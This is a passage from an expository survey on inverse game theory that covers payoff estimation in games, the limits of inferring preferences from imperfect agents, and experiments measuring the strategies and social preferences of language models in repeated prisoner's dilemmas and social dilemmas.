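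Lantao Yu, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon extended maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to Markov games in 2019. They assume that players respond to each other with logit noise. One part of their system generates play, and another uses a candidate reward function to distinguish generated play from recorded play. Training the two against each other improves both the generated play and the estimated rewards.

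Even good payoff estimates can give bad predictions if a game has several equilibria. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning that players trained on estimated payoffs may settle on an equilibrium that does arbitrarily badly in the original game.

### Finding every payoff that fits

Barbara and colleagues ask how many rounds an observer must see to find the whole set of payoffs that would make the observed play a Nash equilibrium. They do not choose among these candidates, but a researcher can narrow the set using other knowledge, for example that the game is symmetric.

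In general, no fixed number of rounds is enough to tell which payoffs are consistent with a player's strategy. Suppose a player has defected in each of 1,000 rounds. If her strategy is never to cooperate, defecting may be better for her by any amount. But if her strategy is to cooperate with probability 1 in 10,000 each round, equilibrium requires her to be exactly indifferent between the two moves, which is true for a much smaller set of payoffs. She would still have about a 90% chance of defecting in all 1,000 rounds. An observer would need about 30,000 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing her cooperate at least once, and this number grows without limit as the probability of cooperating approaches zero.

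The problem becomes solvable if each move that a player ever uses has at least some minimum probability, π. Leaving out constant and minor factors, the number of rounds needed is

ln(1/f) / ln(1/(1 − π)) + (n + ln(1/f)) / ε²

where n is the number of moves available to each player, ε is the error allowed in the payoffs, and f is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The first term covers finding out which moves the players use, and the second covers measuring how often they use them. Halving the allowed error makes the second term four times as large.

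Alternatively, the researcher can assume only that players come within g of their best possible payoff. Rare moves then matter less, because occasionally choosing a bad move lowers a player's payoff only slightly. The number of rounds required becomes (n + ln(1/f)) / (ε²g) when ε is small, so halving g doubles it. The researcher can achieve these rates by estimating how often each player chooses each move, then listing all payoffs for which those frequencies are an equilibrium.

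These are the sample sizes needed to find the boundaries of the set. The set does not shrink to a single game with more data, and it always contains the game in which every payoff is zero.

### When the assumed equilibrium is wrong

All these methods assume that the researcher knows which solution concept, such as Nash or quantal response equilibrium, describes the players. Kashaev and Salcedo (2019), in *Discerning Solution Concepts*, show what can happen if this assumption is wrong. In their example, two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters earns η minus its entry cost if it is alone, and loses the cost if both enter. Each firm's cost varies from market to market and can be negative. The firms know both costs, but the researcher does not know the costs or η.

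If both costs are between 0 and η, each firm wants to enter only if the other stays out. In the Nash equilibria that Kashaev and Salcedo consider, the firm with the lower cost enters. But cautious firms may both stay out because neither knows what the other will do.

Suppose each cost is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Cautious firms with an η of 1 then produce the same data as Nash players with an η of about 0.3. In either case, both firms enter in 25% of markets, exactly one enters in 61%, and neither enters in 14%. The two explanations fit equally well however much data the researcher has.

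The two explanations predict opposite effects from a subsidy. If the government pays one of the firms 0.5 for entering a market that the other stays out of, the share of markets with no firm falls from 14% to 8% under the Nash explanation. Under the other explanation, it rises to 16%, because the subsidy creates more markets in which each firm stays out for fear that the other will enter.

Kashaev and Salcedo show that a researcher can distinguish such explanations if she observes a factor that changes one firm's profits without directly affecting the other's, such as the distance from the market to that firm's headquarters. This factor must vary enough to make entry clearly worthwhile in some markets and clearly unprofitable in others. The researcher can infer the payoffs from these clear cases and then see what the firms do in the doubtful ones.

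### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

So far, the observer has assumed that players choose well, apart from random noise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. Their concern is with AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, since people also make systematic mistakes. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Here are four ways to explain a player who always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma:

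| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| The highest possible joint payoff | Picks the best move for her goal |
| The lowest possible joint payoff | Picks the worst move for her goal |
| To cooperate, for its own sake | Picks the best move for her goal |
| Nothing | Cooperates automatically |

The second explanation reverses both the goal and the planner in the first, so the two make the same predictions in every possible game. We can also extend the last two to fit whatever she would do in any other situation. Watching her play more games therefore cannot show which explanation is right, although it does help when we know a player is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an AI system that inferred the wrong goal in this way and pursued it could do at least half as badly as the worst possible choice.

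A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this does not help:

1. Any complete explanation has to generate the player's behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than a description of that behaviour.
2. The last two explanations in the table add almost nothing to such a description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.
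3. Reversing the goal and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.
4. A sensible account of a human being has to specify many biases and how strong each one is, so it is probably more complex than the explanations in step 2.

The first three steps follow for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, and there are two objections to it. A sensible account could be complex and still be the shortest way to generate complex human behaviour. The reasoning behind the conjecture would also suggest that physicists cannot use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe, which few physicists would accept. These objections do not apply to the third step, because an instruction to pick the worst option is no longer than one to pick the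 best.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They think people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when she is being irrational.

Some methods build these assumptions in. Owain Evans and colleagues specify particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate their strength together with the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another approach, which starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. Researchers can also train the planner on tasks where they already know the person's goal, then use it to interpret her choices elsewhere. Houser and Kurzban used similar reasoning when they measured confusion by people's contributions to computer groupmates.

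Under such assumptions, small changes to the payoffs can be informative. Suppose a player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma follows the logit rule, and her utility is her own points plus w times her co-player's. The experimenter offers a bonus of 1 point if she cooperates, and in some rounds pays it to the co-player instead of her. The co-player does not know about the bonus, so his behavior does not change.

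| Who gets the bonus | She cooperates | Log-odds of cooperating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | −0.84 | |
| She does | 66% | 0.66 | +1.50 |
| Her co-player does | 37% | −0.54 | +0.30 |

The player's own bonus changes the log-odds by λ, and her co-player's bonus changes them by λw. So λ is 1.5 and w is 0.30/1.50 = 0.2. The experimenter can work out both without knowing what she expects her co-player to do.

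If she responded only to her co-player's bonus, the same calculation would imply that she cares only about his points. Most researchers would suspect instead that she was reading the wrong number in each cell of the payoff table. Her choices fit both explanations, and the researchers would prefer the second because of what they already believe about people.

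## What strategies do language models play in repeated games?

Researchers can interpret people's moves using decades of evidence about which strategies people tend to use. They know much less about the strategies language models use. These models are AI systems that produce text and can play a game by reading its rules and writing a move. Most studies of them borrow their methods and lists of candidate strategies from research on people.

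### People playing with GPT-5.2

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each person played seven supergames with δ = 0.8. Players earned 30 points each for mutual cooperation and 17 each for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned 0. GPT-5.2 started every supergame with no memory of earlier ones.

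People played with GPT-5.2 in three treatments. They cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not chat with it, 84% when they could chat once before each supergame, and 85% when they could chat before every round. In a fourth treatment, people played with another person and could chat before every round. Their cooperation rate was about 8 percentage points lower than that of people who could chat with GPT-5.2 before every round.

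Anwar and Georgalos used strategy frequency estimation with the same six candidates as Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 study. (T2 answers a defection with two rounds of defection.)

| Player | Chat | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay-lose-shift | T2 | Tremble rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with GPT-5.2 | None | 40% | 6% | 9% | 40% | 5% | 0% | 17% |
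| Person with GPT-5.2 | Once per supergame | 2% | 14% | 8% | 56% | 12% | 8% | 9% |
| Person with GPT-5.2 | Every round | 6% | 40% | 0% | 12% | 21% | 21% | 10% |
| Person with person | Every round | 5% | 15% | 40% | 28% | 8% | 5% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 0% | 0% | 90% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once per supergame | 0% | 5% | 47% | 43% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Every round | 0% | 23% | 64% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 3% |

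Tit-for-tat describes GPT-5.2's play best in all three treatments. The shares of other strategies vary a good deal, but Anwar and Georgalos attribute this to the different histories the model encountered, not to a change in how it plays. It opened with cooperation in at least 90% of supergames, whether or not people could chat.

Among people who could chat every round, the most common strategy was "always cooperate" when the partner was GPT-5.2 and tit-for-tat when the partner was another person. The difference in how often they played tit-for-tat is clearly significant. The difference for "always cooperate", 40% with GPT-5.2 and 15% with another person, falls just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06).

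### Few rounds separate the strategies

Only rounds after a defection can distinguish the cooperative strategies. These were 47% of rounds without chat, 29% between people, and 16% in each treatment where people chatted with GPT-5.2. Anwar and Georgalos therefore warn that the shares describe play consistent with a strategy and do not establish what a person would do after a defection. The 90% estimate for GPT-5.2 without chat is the most reliable of the model's shares, because people defected often enough to show how it responds.

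Who defected first also affects which strategy people appear to play. When cooperation with GPT-5.2 broke down in the treatment with chat every round, the person had defected first in 95% of cases. Under both always cooperate and tit-for-tat, she would then go back to cooperating. The two strategies differ only if GPT-5.2 retaliates while she cooperates, so the data mostly show whether people hit back at a punishment they had provoked. Someone who accepts that punishment as deserved will look like an unconditional cooperator, even if she would never tolerate an unprovoked defection. When two people play and one defects first, the other does face an unprovoked defection. This difference may explain part of the apparent shift from tit-for-tat to always cooperate.

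The two treatments also differed in location and chat time. People who played with each other were at a laboratory in Birmingham and had 40 seconds to chat, while those who chatted with GPT-5.2 were in Lancaster and had 120 seconds, to allow for the model's delays.

The messages are a second source of evidence about strategies. When GPT-5.2 stated a rule, it was a reciprocal or trigger rule 98% of the time, which agrees with the strategies estimated from its play. Human messages are less informative. In the treatment with human partners, nobody stated anything like tit-for-tat, although its estimated share was 40%. Players also don't always do what they say. In the treatment where people and GPT-5.2 could chat every round, players who had threatened to punish a defection did so only half the time when one occurred.

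### Older and newer models

Early results suggested that language models played rigidly. In work by Elif Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 tended not to forgive an opponent who had defected once, and its cooperation did not vary with the continuation probability. In an earlier experiment, GPT-3.5 cooperated at a high rate that hardly changed with either the continuation probability or the reward for cooperating.

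GPT-5.2 still retaliates readily. Without chat, it punished defections for 2.4 rounds on average, longer than people did. But a tit-for-tat player also punishes for as long as the co-player keeps defecting, so a player that punishes for many rounds may still be willing to forgive. Anwar and Georgalos used only one continuation probability, so their experiment cannot show whether GPT-5.2 plays differently when that probability changes.

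Other models play differently. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next table shows how often some of the models cooperated after each move by the co-player.

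| Model | After the co-player cooperated | After the co-player defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% |

Affonso describes Claude Opus 4.6 as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models as closer to grim trigger, because the Gemini models cooperate even less often after a defection. This inference is weak, since both strategies defect in the round after a defection and differ only once the co-player has returned to cooperation. Distinguishing them requires looking separately at rounds in which the model defected and the co-player cooperated.

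Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth and last. None of the six strategies that Anwar and Georgalos used can produce this drop, because none of them depends on the round number. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

Cooperation can also change a great deal between generations of one developer's models. It fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable, because sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other as well as scripted co-players, while nine larger ones played only scripted co-players, once in each combination. Anthropic's small models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger ones about 70%, but they did not face the same opponents.

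### Q-learning algorithms

With a simpler kind of AI player, researchers can read the strategy directly. A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each move in each situation. It usually picks the move with the higher value, sometimes tries the other, and updates the value of the move it made:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (points earned + δ × best value in the next situation)

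Here α is the learning rate, not the envy parameter. Suppose an algorithm has α = 0.15 and δ = 0.9, and its estimated value for cooperating after mutual defection is 10. It cooperates, scores 3 points and reaches a situation where the best move has an estimated value of 12. Its estimate for cooperating after mutual defection then rises to 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (3 + 0.9 × 12) = 10.57.

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, trained pairs of these algorithms until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds. They used the payoffs from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, with four values of δ from 0.5 to 0.95, and repeated each of the 12 treatments 1,000 times. On average, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 treatments, and the difference was significant in eight. With δ = 0.75 and 40 points for mutual cooperation, people cooperated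 about 60% of the time and the algorithms less than 1%. Algorithms that explored much more during training cooperated more than people, but only where δ and the reward for mutual cooperation were very high.

Where humans and algorithms both cooperated often, they used different strategies. Variants of tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for 83% to 95% of human play. The algorithms sometimes learned tit-for-tat, but they relied more on win-stay-lose-shift and on a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two players who use win-shift-lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, they average 2 points a round, compared with 3 for steady mutual cooperation. The strategy is also easy to exploit, since a co-player who always defects alternates between earning 5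 points and 1 point.

Algorithms can learn such a poor strategy by accident. If two algorithms have been defecting and happen to try cooperating at about the same time, both earn the reward for mutual cooperation. This raises the value they assign to cooperating after mutual defection, but it doesn't teach them to cooperate after mutual cooperation.

Statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the human strategies are enough to describe how the algorithms play. But the algorithms' strategies depended on how Kasberger and colleagues trained them. When groups of ten algorithms changed partners after every supergame, as people do in experiments, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation also fell below 10% in most treatments.

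### Models that alternate

Some language models alternate too. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play four kinds of game for ten rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be. In the prisoner's dilemma without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its move from one round to the next 85% of the time, and Granite 3.3 8B 95% of the time. When the players first exchanged a one-sentence message, these rates fell to 13% and 24%. Falcon and Gemma alternated far less without messages.

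Random choice cannot explain this alternation. A player who cooperates with probability p in every round changes her move with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Mutual tit-for-tat cannot explain it either. Two tit-for-tat players who open with the same move repeat it forever. If they open with different moves, they alternate, but one cooperates while the other defects. Among the perfectly alternating pairs whose timing Lorè and colleagues report, most cooperated together and defected together.

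The usual methods would handle such a player badly. Suppose two players both alternate between C and D for ten rounds, starting with C, and the tremble rate is 10%.

| Strategy | Moves that fit | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Win-shift-lose-shift, starting with cooperation | 10 of 10 | 0.35 |
| Always cooperate | 5 of 10 | 0.000006 |
| Always defect | 5 of 10 | 0.000006 |
| Grim trigger | 5 of 10 | 0.000006 |
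| Win-stay-lose-shift | 5 of 10 | 0.000006 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 of 10 | 0.0000000009 |

If the list lacked its first strategy, the researcher would have to assign each player to one of four strategies that mispredict half of its moves. If everyone in the sample played this way, the estimated tremble rate would rise to 50%, which should make her suspicious. GPT-5.2's rate of 2% to 3% is reassuring by comparison, although a low rate is easier to get when most rounds are cooperative.

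Win-shift-lose-shift probably doesn't describe Qwen and Granite either. In Harmony, a game in which one move is better for each player whatever the other does, both Qwen players switched moves every round in 591 of 600 pairs. In about 27% of these pairs, the players alternated out of step, so they never made the same move in the same round. Win-shift-lose-shift would prescribe the same move every round in those pairs. Never repeating one's own last move fits both the pairs that alternated in step and those that alternated out of step.

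In Harmony, the worse move earns at least 3 points less, so alternating between moves is hard to see as a strategy. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may simply tend not to repeat the move they wrote last. Testing this would require varying how the prompt presents earlier rounds, which they did not do.

### Training a classifier to recognise strategies

Researchers can train a machine-learning classifier on simulated games where each player's strategy is known, instead of calculating likelihoods. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) simulated players who used always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift, some with a 5% error rate, and recorded each move with the outcome of the previous round. In games with errors, the best classifier was a neural network that processes the rounds in order. It identified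 the right strategy about 94% of the time.

They then applied the method to ten-round games between language models and kept only the games in which it gave one strategy a probability above 90% for each player.

| Model | Most common strategies |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Always cooperate (32%), win-stay-lose-shift (30%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Win-stay-lose-shift (47%) |
| Mistral Large | Tit-for-tat (30%), always cooperate (26%) |
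| GPT-4o | Win-stay-lose-shift (34%), always cooperate (26%) |

The 94% accuracy applies to simulated players who use one of the four strategies. Like strategy frequency estimation, the classifier only compares its candidates with each other, however high its confidence. Grim trigger is not one of the four candidates. If a co-player defects once and then keeps cooperating, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift both defect for the rest of the game, so some of the play classified as win-stay-lose-shift in the table could be grim trigger.

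Games that fit several strategies also inflate the figures, because Huynh and colleagues used fixed rules to add every matching label. If every game consisted of ten rounds of mutual cooperation, this method would give always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift a share of one third each.

The study also reports that strategies depend on the language of the prompt, but it is inconsistent about how. In the main results, Arabic prompts produce the most unconditional defection, followed by Vietnamese. In the appendix, English produces the most unconditional defection and Vietnamese the most unconditional cooperation. The study is therefore better evidence that language can matter than evidence of any particular language's effect. Its description of Llama is also inconsistent, since the conclusion says that Llama often plays always-defect, while the main results emphasise win-stay-lose-shift.

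*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) is more cautious with the same four strategies. It checks which of them reproduce all ten of a player's moves, and assigns a single strategy only when exactly one does. For a player who always cooperated with a cooperator, three strategies match, and it reports all three. This is less informative, but it avoids choosing between strategies that the moves can't distinguish. However, a single slip by the player rules out the correct strategy.

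### Making the co-player defect

With language models, researchers can easily produce the missing histories by scripting the co-player's moves. A short script can distinguish strategies that would look identical over any number of cooperative rounds. For example, the co-player might play C, D, D, C, C, C, where C is cooperate and D is defect.

| Strategy | Moves if the co-player always cooperates | Moves against the script |
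|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C C C | C C C C C C |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C C C C | C C D D C C |
| Grim trigger | C C C C C C | C C D D D D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C C C C C C | C C D C C C |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C C C C C C | C C C D C C |
| Win-shift-lose-shift, starting with cooperation | C D D D D D | C D C D D D |
| Never repeat the last move | C D C D C D | C D C D C D |

Several of these sequences differ by only one move, so the researcher needs to repeat the script to tell a strategy from a slip.

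Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, used a much larger set of co-players, with 240 known strategies. In some games the co-player also changed strategy halfway through, which shows how a model responds when a previously cooperative partner starts to defect. Their comparison with people is unreliable because it had only ten participants, and because the paper reports in one place that models adapted faster than people and in another that models adapted more slowly.

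The prompt in that experiment told the models that they were playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma, which invites them to repeat what they have read about the game. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini justified opening with cooperation by citing tit-for-tat as highly effective. It also wrote that a 75% chance of ending after each round gave an expected length of four rounds, when the correct length is 1.33. δ would then be 0.25, which with the standard payoffs is too low for cooperation to earn more than defection against a partner who retaliates. Gemini may have repeated the textbook advice without checking whether it applied. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) avoids part of this problem by not telling the models the name of the game or the scripted co-player's strategy.

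### A thousand runs are not a thousand players

If tit-for-tat has a share of 90% among people, roughly nine in ten people use it. The same estimate for GPT-5.2 describes only how one model plays across repeated runs. More runs give a more precise estimate of how that model responds to those prompts and co-players, but they don't show how other models would play. Two copies that play each other also influence each other's moves, so Lorè and colleagues resampled whole pairs when they calculated their margins of error.

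Results also vary with the wording of the prompt. Suppose a model's cooperation rate varies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between equally sensible prompts and 50 between runs of the same prompt. After 1,000 runs of one prompt, the standard error is 1.6 points for that prompt's cooperation rate, but 20 points for the model's average across prompts. Splitting the same 1,000 runs evenly among 20 prompts reduces the latter to √(20²/20 + 50²/1000) = 4.7 points.

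*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) sets out a test of this kind. It keeps the game fixed and varies how the prompt describes the player's persona, the rules and the earlier rounds, with 30 runs of each version. The handling of unreadable answers can also affect the results. If a model twice fails to give a readable answer, the program records a defection, so an observer who saw only the moves could mistake a formatting error for a deliberate defection.

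## What social preferences do language models' choices reveal?

A language model that shares money in a dictator game behaves as if it put some weight on the recipient's payoff. Researchers can estimate that weight with the methods they use for people. As with people, an estimate from one task may not hold in another, and mistakes can look like preferences. But researchers can give one model thousands of choices, and when the developer has published the model's parameters, they can also examine the calculations behind a choice.

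Early studies tested whether a model's choices were consistent. In 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues applied revealed-preference tests to OpenAI's GPT. According to *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), such studies found substantial consistency and effects of context. Later work estimated the preferences themselves. In 2026, for example, Thomas Cook and colleagues estimated inequity aversion from dictator-style choices. Abels and colleagues tested whether estimates from such tasks predict what a model does in a game.

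### Preferences and mistakes in one formula

Their method, the Preference-Behavior Model, is a form of inverse game theory that combines a utility function with several ways of choosing badly. If X is the language model's total earnings, Y its partner's, and E an environmental outcome, its utility is

U = {m[(1 − a)X + aY] − g|X − Y| + eE} / 10

The weight on money is m, and a is the share of m that goes to the partner's earnings. The weight on the gap between the players is g, which is positive for a player who dislikes inequality and negative for one who likes it. The weight on the environment is e. The absolute values of m, g and e add up to one, which fixes the scale of utility.

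This function leaves out some common human preferences. If the environment is not at stake, the weight on the partner's payoff is a + g/m when the player is ahead and a − g/m when she is behind. These weights add up to 2a, which cannot be negative. The function therefore cannot represent anyone who dislikes being behind more than being ahead, although Fehr and Schmidt assumed many people do. It also cannot represent Bruhin and colleagues' behindness-averse type.

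Five further parameters describe how preferences turn into moves:

- **Precision** is the λ of the logit choice rule.
- **Discounting** reduces the value of what happens in later rounds.
- **Short planning** is the probability that the player considers only the current round.
- **Repetition** is a tendency to repeat the previous move, or to avoid it.
- **Lapses** are moves that the player picks at random.

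With 11 possible moves in each round, the probability of a move is

P(move) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_ahead + ωP_now] + ε/11

where ε is the lapse rate and ω is the probability of short planning. P_ahead and P_now are the logit probabilities for a player who plans to the end of the game and for one who considers only the current round. Both include the repetition tendency.

To see why planning matters, suppose a player has 10 tokens in each round of a public goods game. Each token contributed returns 0.6 tokens to the player and 0.6 to the partner, and the partner copies the player's contribution from the previous round.

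| Player | Contribution in the second-to-last round | Contribution in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, plans ahead | 10 | 0 |
| Selfish, considers only the current round | 0 | 0 |
| Values both payoffs equally, considers only the current round | 10 | 10 |

If the selfish planner contributes a token in the second-to-last round, she loses 0.4 in that round and gains 0.6 in the last, so contributing is worthwhile as long as she values the last round at least two thirds as much as the current one. An observer who saw only the second-to-last round could not tell her from the altruist. Abels and colleagues estimate all the parameters together, so uncertainty about how a player plans also widens the range of plausible preferences.

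### Three dilemmas and fifteen tests

They studied three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in three games that last between one and five rounds:

- **Public goods game.** Contributing costs the player money and benefits the partner. It helps the environment in some scenarios and harms it in others, so a player who cares about the partner and one who cares about the environment sometimes want opposite things.
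- **Collective-risk dilemma.** If the two players' contributions fall short of a threshold, both may lose part of the money they kept, and the environment may suffer too.
- **Common-pool resource dilemma.** Both players draw on a shared stock. Heavy use lowers the return on everyone's effort and can make the stock collapse.

Each game had 500 scenarios, with different payoffs, initial gaps in earnings and environmental stakes. The language models played 100 of them ten times each and the rest once. The partner followed a scripted rule, which the prompt disclosed. This removes most of the uncertainty about players' beliefs that makes human play hard to interpret.

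The models also took fifteen tests with 220 choices in total, and ten of these tests came from earlier research, including Bruhin and colleagues' 39 dictator games, Kerschbamer's equality equivalence test and a set of giving budgets. Some of the others offered a choice between money for the player and money for an environmental cause. None of the tests had later rounds, so the researchers fitted only the preferences, precision and lapses.

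### Generous in tests, selfish in games

When the prompt did not tell the models what to value, their choices in the tests implied that a was about 0.5, meaning they valued the partner's earnings as much as their own. In all three games, however, a was close to zero, as it would be for a selfish player.

The weight on the environment was also high in the tests and lower in the games. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both.

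Poor planning can't explain the difference. Abels and colleagues used the test results to predict moves in the last round of each game, when players have nothing left to plan for. In every game, all three language models earned more for themselves than predicted. Muse and Qwen left their partners with little in the public goods game, but partners did better in the other two games, where even a selfish player has reason to prevent a collective loss or avoid overusing the stock.

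The result resembles what Blanco and colleagues found with students, whose choices in a dictator game barely predicted their contributions to a public good. It also gives us reason to doubt that an inequity-aversion estimate from dictator choices describes a language model's behavior in general.

It is unclear why the models were less generous in the games. Abels and colleagues note that the tests present isolated decisions, while the games require models to balance several competing aims at once. The partner could also matter. A model that reads the exact rule its partner follows may treat the partner as a program with no interests. People also share less with a machine when nobody receives its earnings. Games with human partners, or with partners whose rule the prompt does not disclose, would help show whether the partner matters.

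### Telling models what to value

The researchers also wrote 24 personas in ordinary language. For example, one cares only about other people's earnings, and another cares about its own earnings and equality. The personas cover every combination of caring or not about money, caring or not about the environment, and liking, disliking or ignoring inequality. Each combination that includes caring about money has three versions, with an a of 0, 0.5 or 1. One persona cares about nothing, and the other 23 correspond to specific weights. The table compares some of these intended weights with the average estimates.

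| Weight | Intended | Estimate from games | Estimate from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the weight on money (a) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share of the weight on money (a) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality (g) | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality (g) | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Inequality (g) | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Money (m) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money (m) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
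| Money (m) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

Models instructed to care only about their partner's earnings mostly did so, in both the games and the tests. They can therefore play generously, and their selfish play without a persona is a default.

Small differences between personas often didn't show in the games. A persona with a weight of a third on money looked much like one with a weight of a half. The persona that cared only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, but 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. Restraint in that game can protect both earnings and the environment, so a player's moves may give less evidence about which of the two it values.

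Someone who writes a persona to represent a user's priorities can expect a language model to follow the main priority, but not to balance several as intended.

### Do the estimates predict other games?

The estimated weights predicted choices in unseen scenarios of the same game better than the intended weights did, even when Abels and colleagues held the intended weights fixed and fitted the behavioural parameters. The models' departures from their instructions were therefore at least partly systematic.

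They then used all the parameters estimated in one game, unchanged, to predict play in another, and compared these predictions with those for a player who has the intended weights and almost always makes the best move. In most cases, the transferred estimates predicted the chosen move more often. The exceptions were small and involved the common-pool dilemma. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma were the most useful, perhaps because that game combines a personal cost of contributing, as in the public goods game, with a collective loss to avoid.

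This is a much better result than Blanco and colleagues obtained with people, but the personas made the task easier. They ranged from complete selfishness to complete altruism and from loving inequality to hating it, while the students in a group differ much less from one another. Estimates that can separate such extreme players may not separate two models with similar defaults. The agreement between games without a persona is also limited evidence, since it is only that three language models had values of a near zero in three games.

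Abels and colleagues name other limits. The games were short and used scripted partners, and each game and persona had only one wording. The utility function leaves out motives such as reciprocity. Fitting preferences and mistakes together also does not guarantee that the data can separate them.

### Token scores as utilities

These estimates all infer utilities from choices, but with some language models researchers can observe something close to the utilities themselves. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible token, then draws one at random, favouring those with higher scores. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the draw follows the logit choice rule, with the scores as utilities and a precision of 1/temperature.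 If the model has to answer "A" or "B", researchers can measure how strongly it prefers one option from a single reading of the difference between the two scores. With closed models, they have to ask the same question many times and estimate the difference from the answers.

Buchanan and Foster used this to measure attitudes to risk, not altruism. Twelve language models chose between investments with an expected return of μ per cent and a standard deviation of σ per cent. The researchers assumed a utility of

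V = μ − r(σ² + μ²)

where r measures risk aversion. Suppose one investment returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. A player takes the riskier one if r is below 7/1,244, or about 0.0056. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B, which would take it, to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, which would not. All twelve models were averse to risk.

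They also tested whether the choices were consistent enough to make such an estimate meaningful. Every model preferred an investment with a higher return and a lower risk, and preferences across different pairs rarely formed a cycle. But many models were sensitive to things that should not matter, as the table shows for six of them. The first two columns run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect consistency.

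| Model | Treats identical options alike | Ignores an irrelevant third option | Change in the score gap per unit of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.48 |

In the first test, A and B were the same investment, so a consistent chooser would pick each label half the time. A value near zero means that the model almost always picked the same label. The second test included a third investment that was worse than both originals. A value of 0.12 means that adding it changed the odds between the original two by a factor of about 15.

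These numbers are hard to compare between models because some models' scores respond much more strongly than others', as the last column shows. A disturbance worth one unit of V moves the log-odds by 1.48 for Gemma 4 but only 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B, so Llama may look more consistent simply because its scores respond weakly to everything. Weak responses can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini's scores respond strongly and it still largely ignored the third option.

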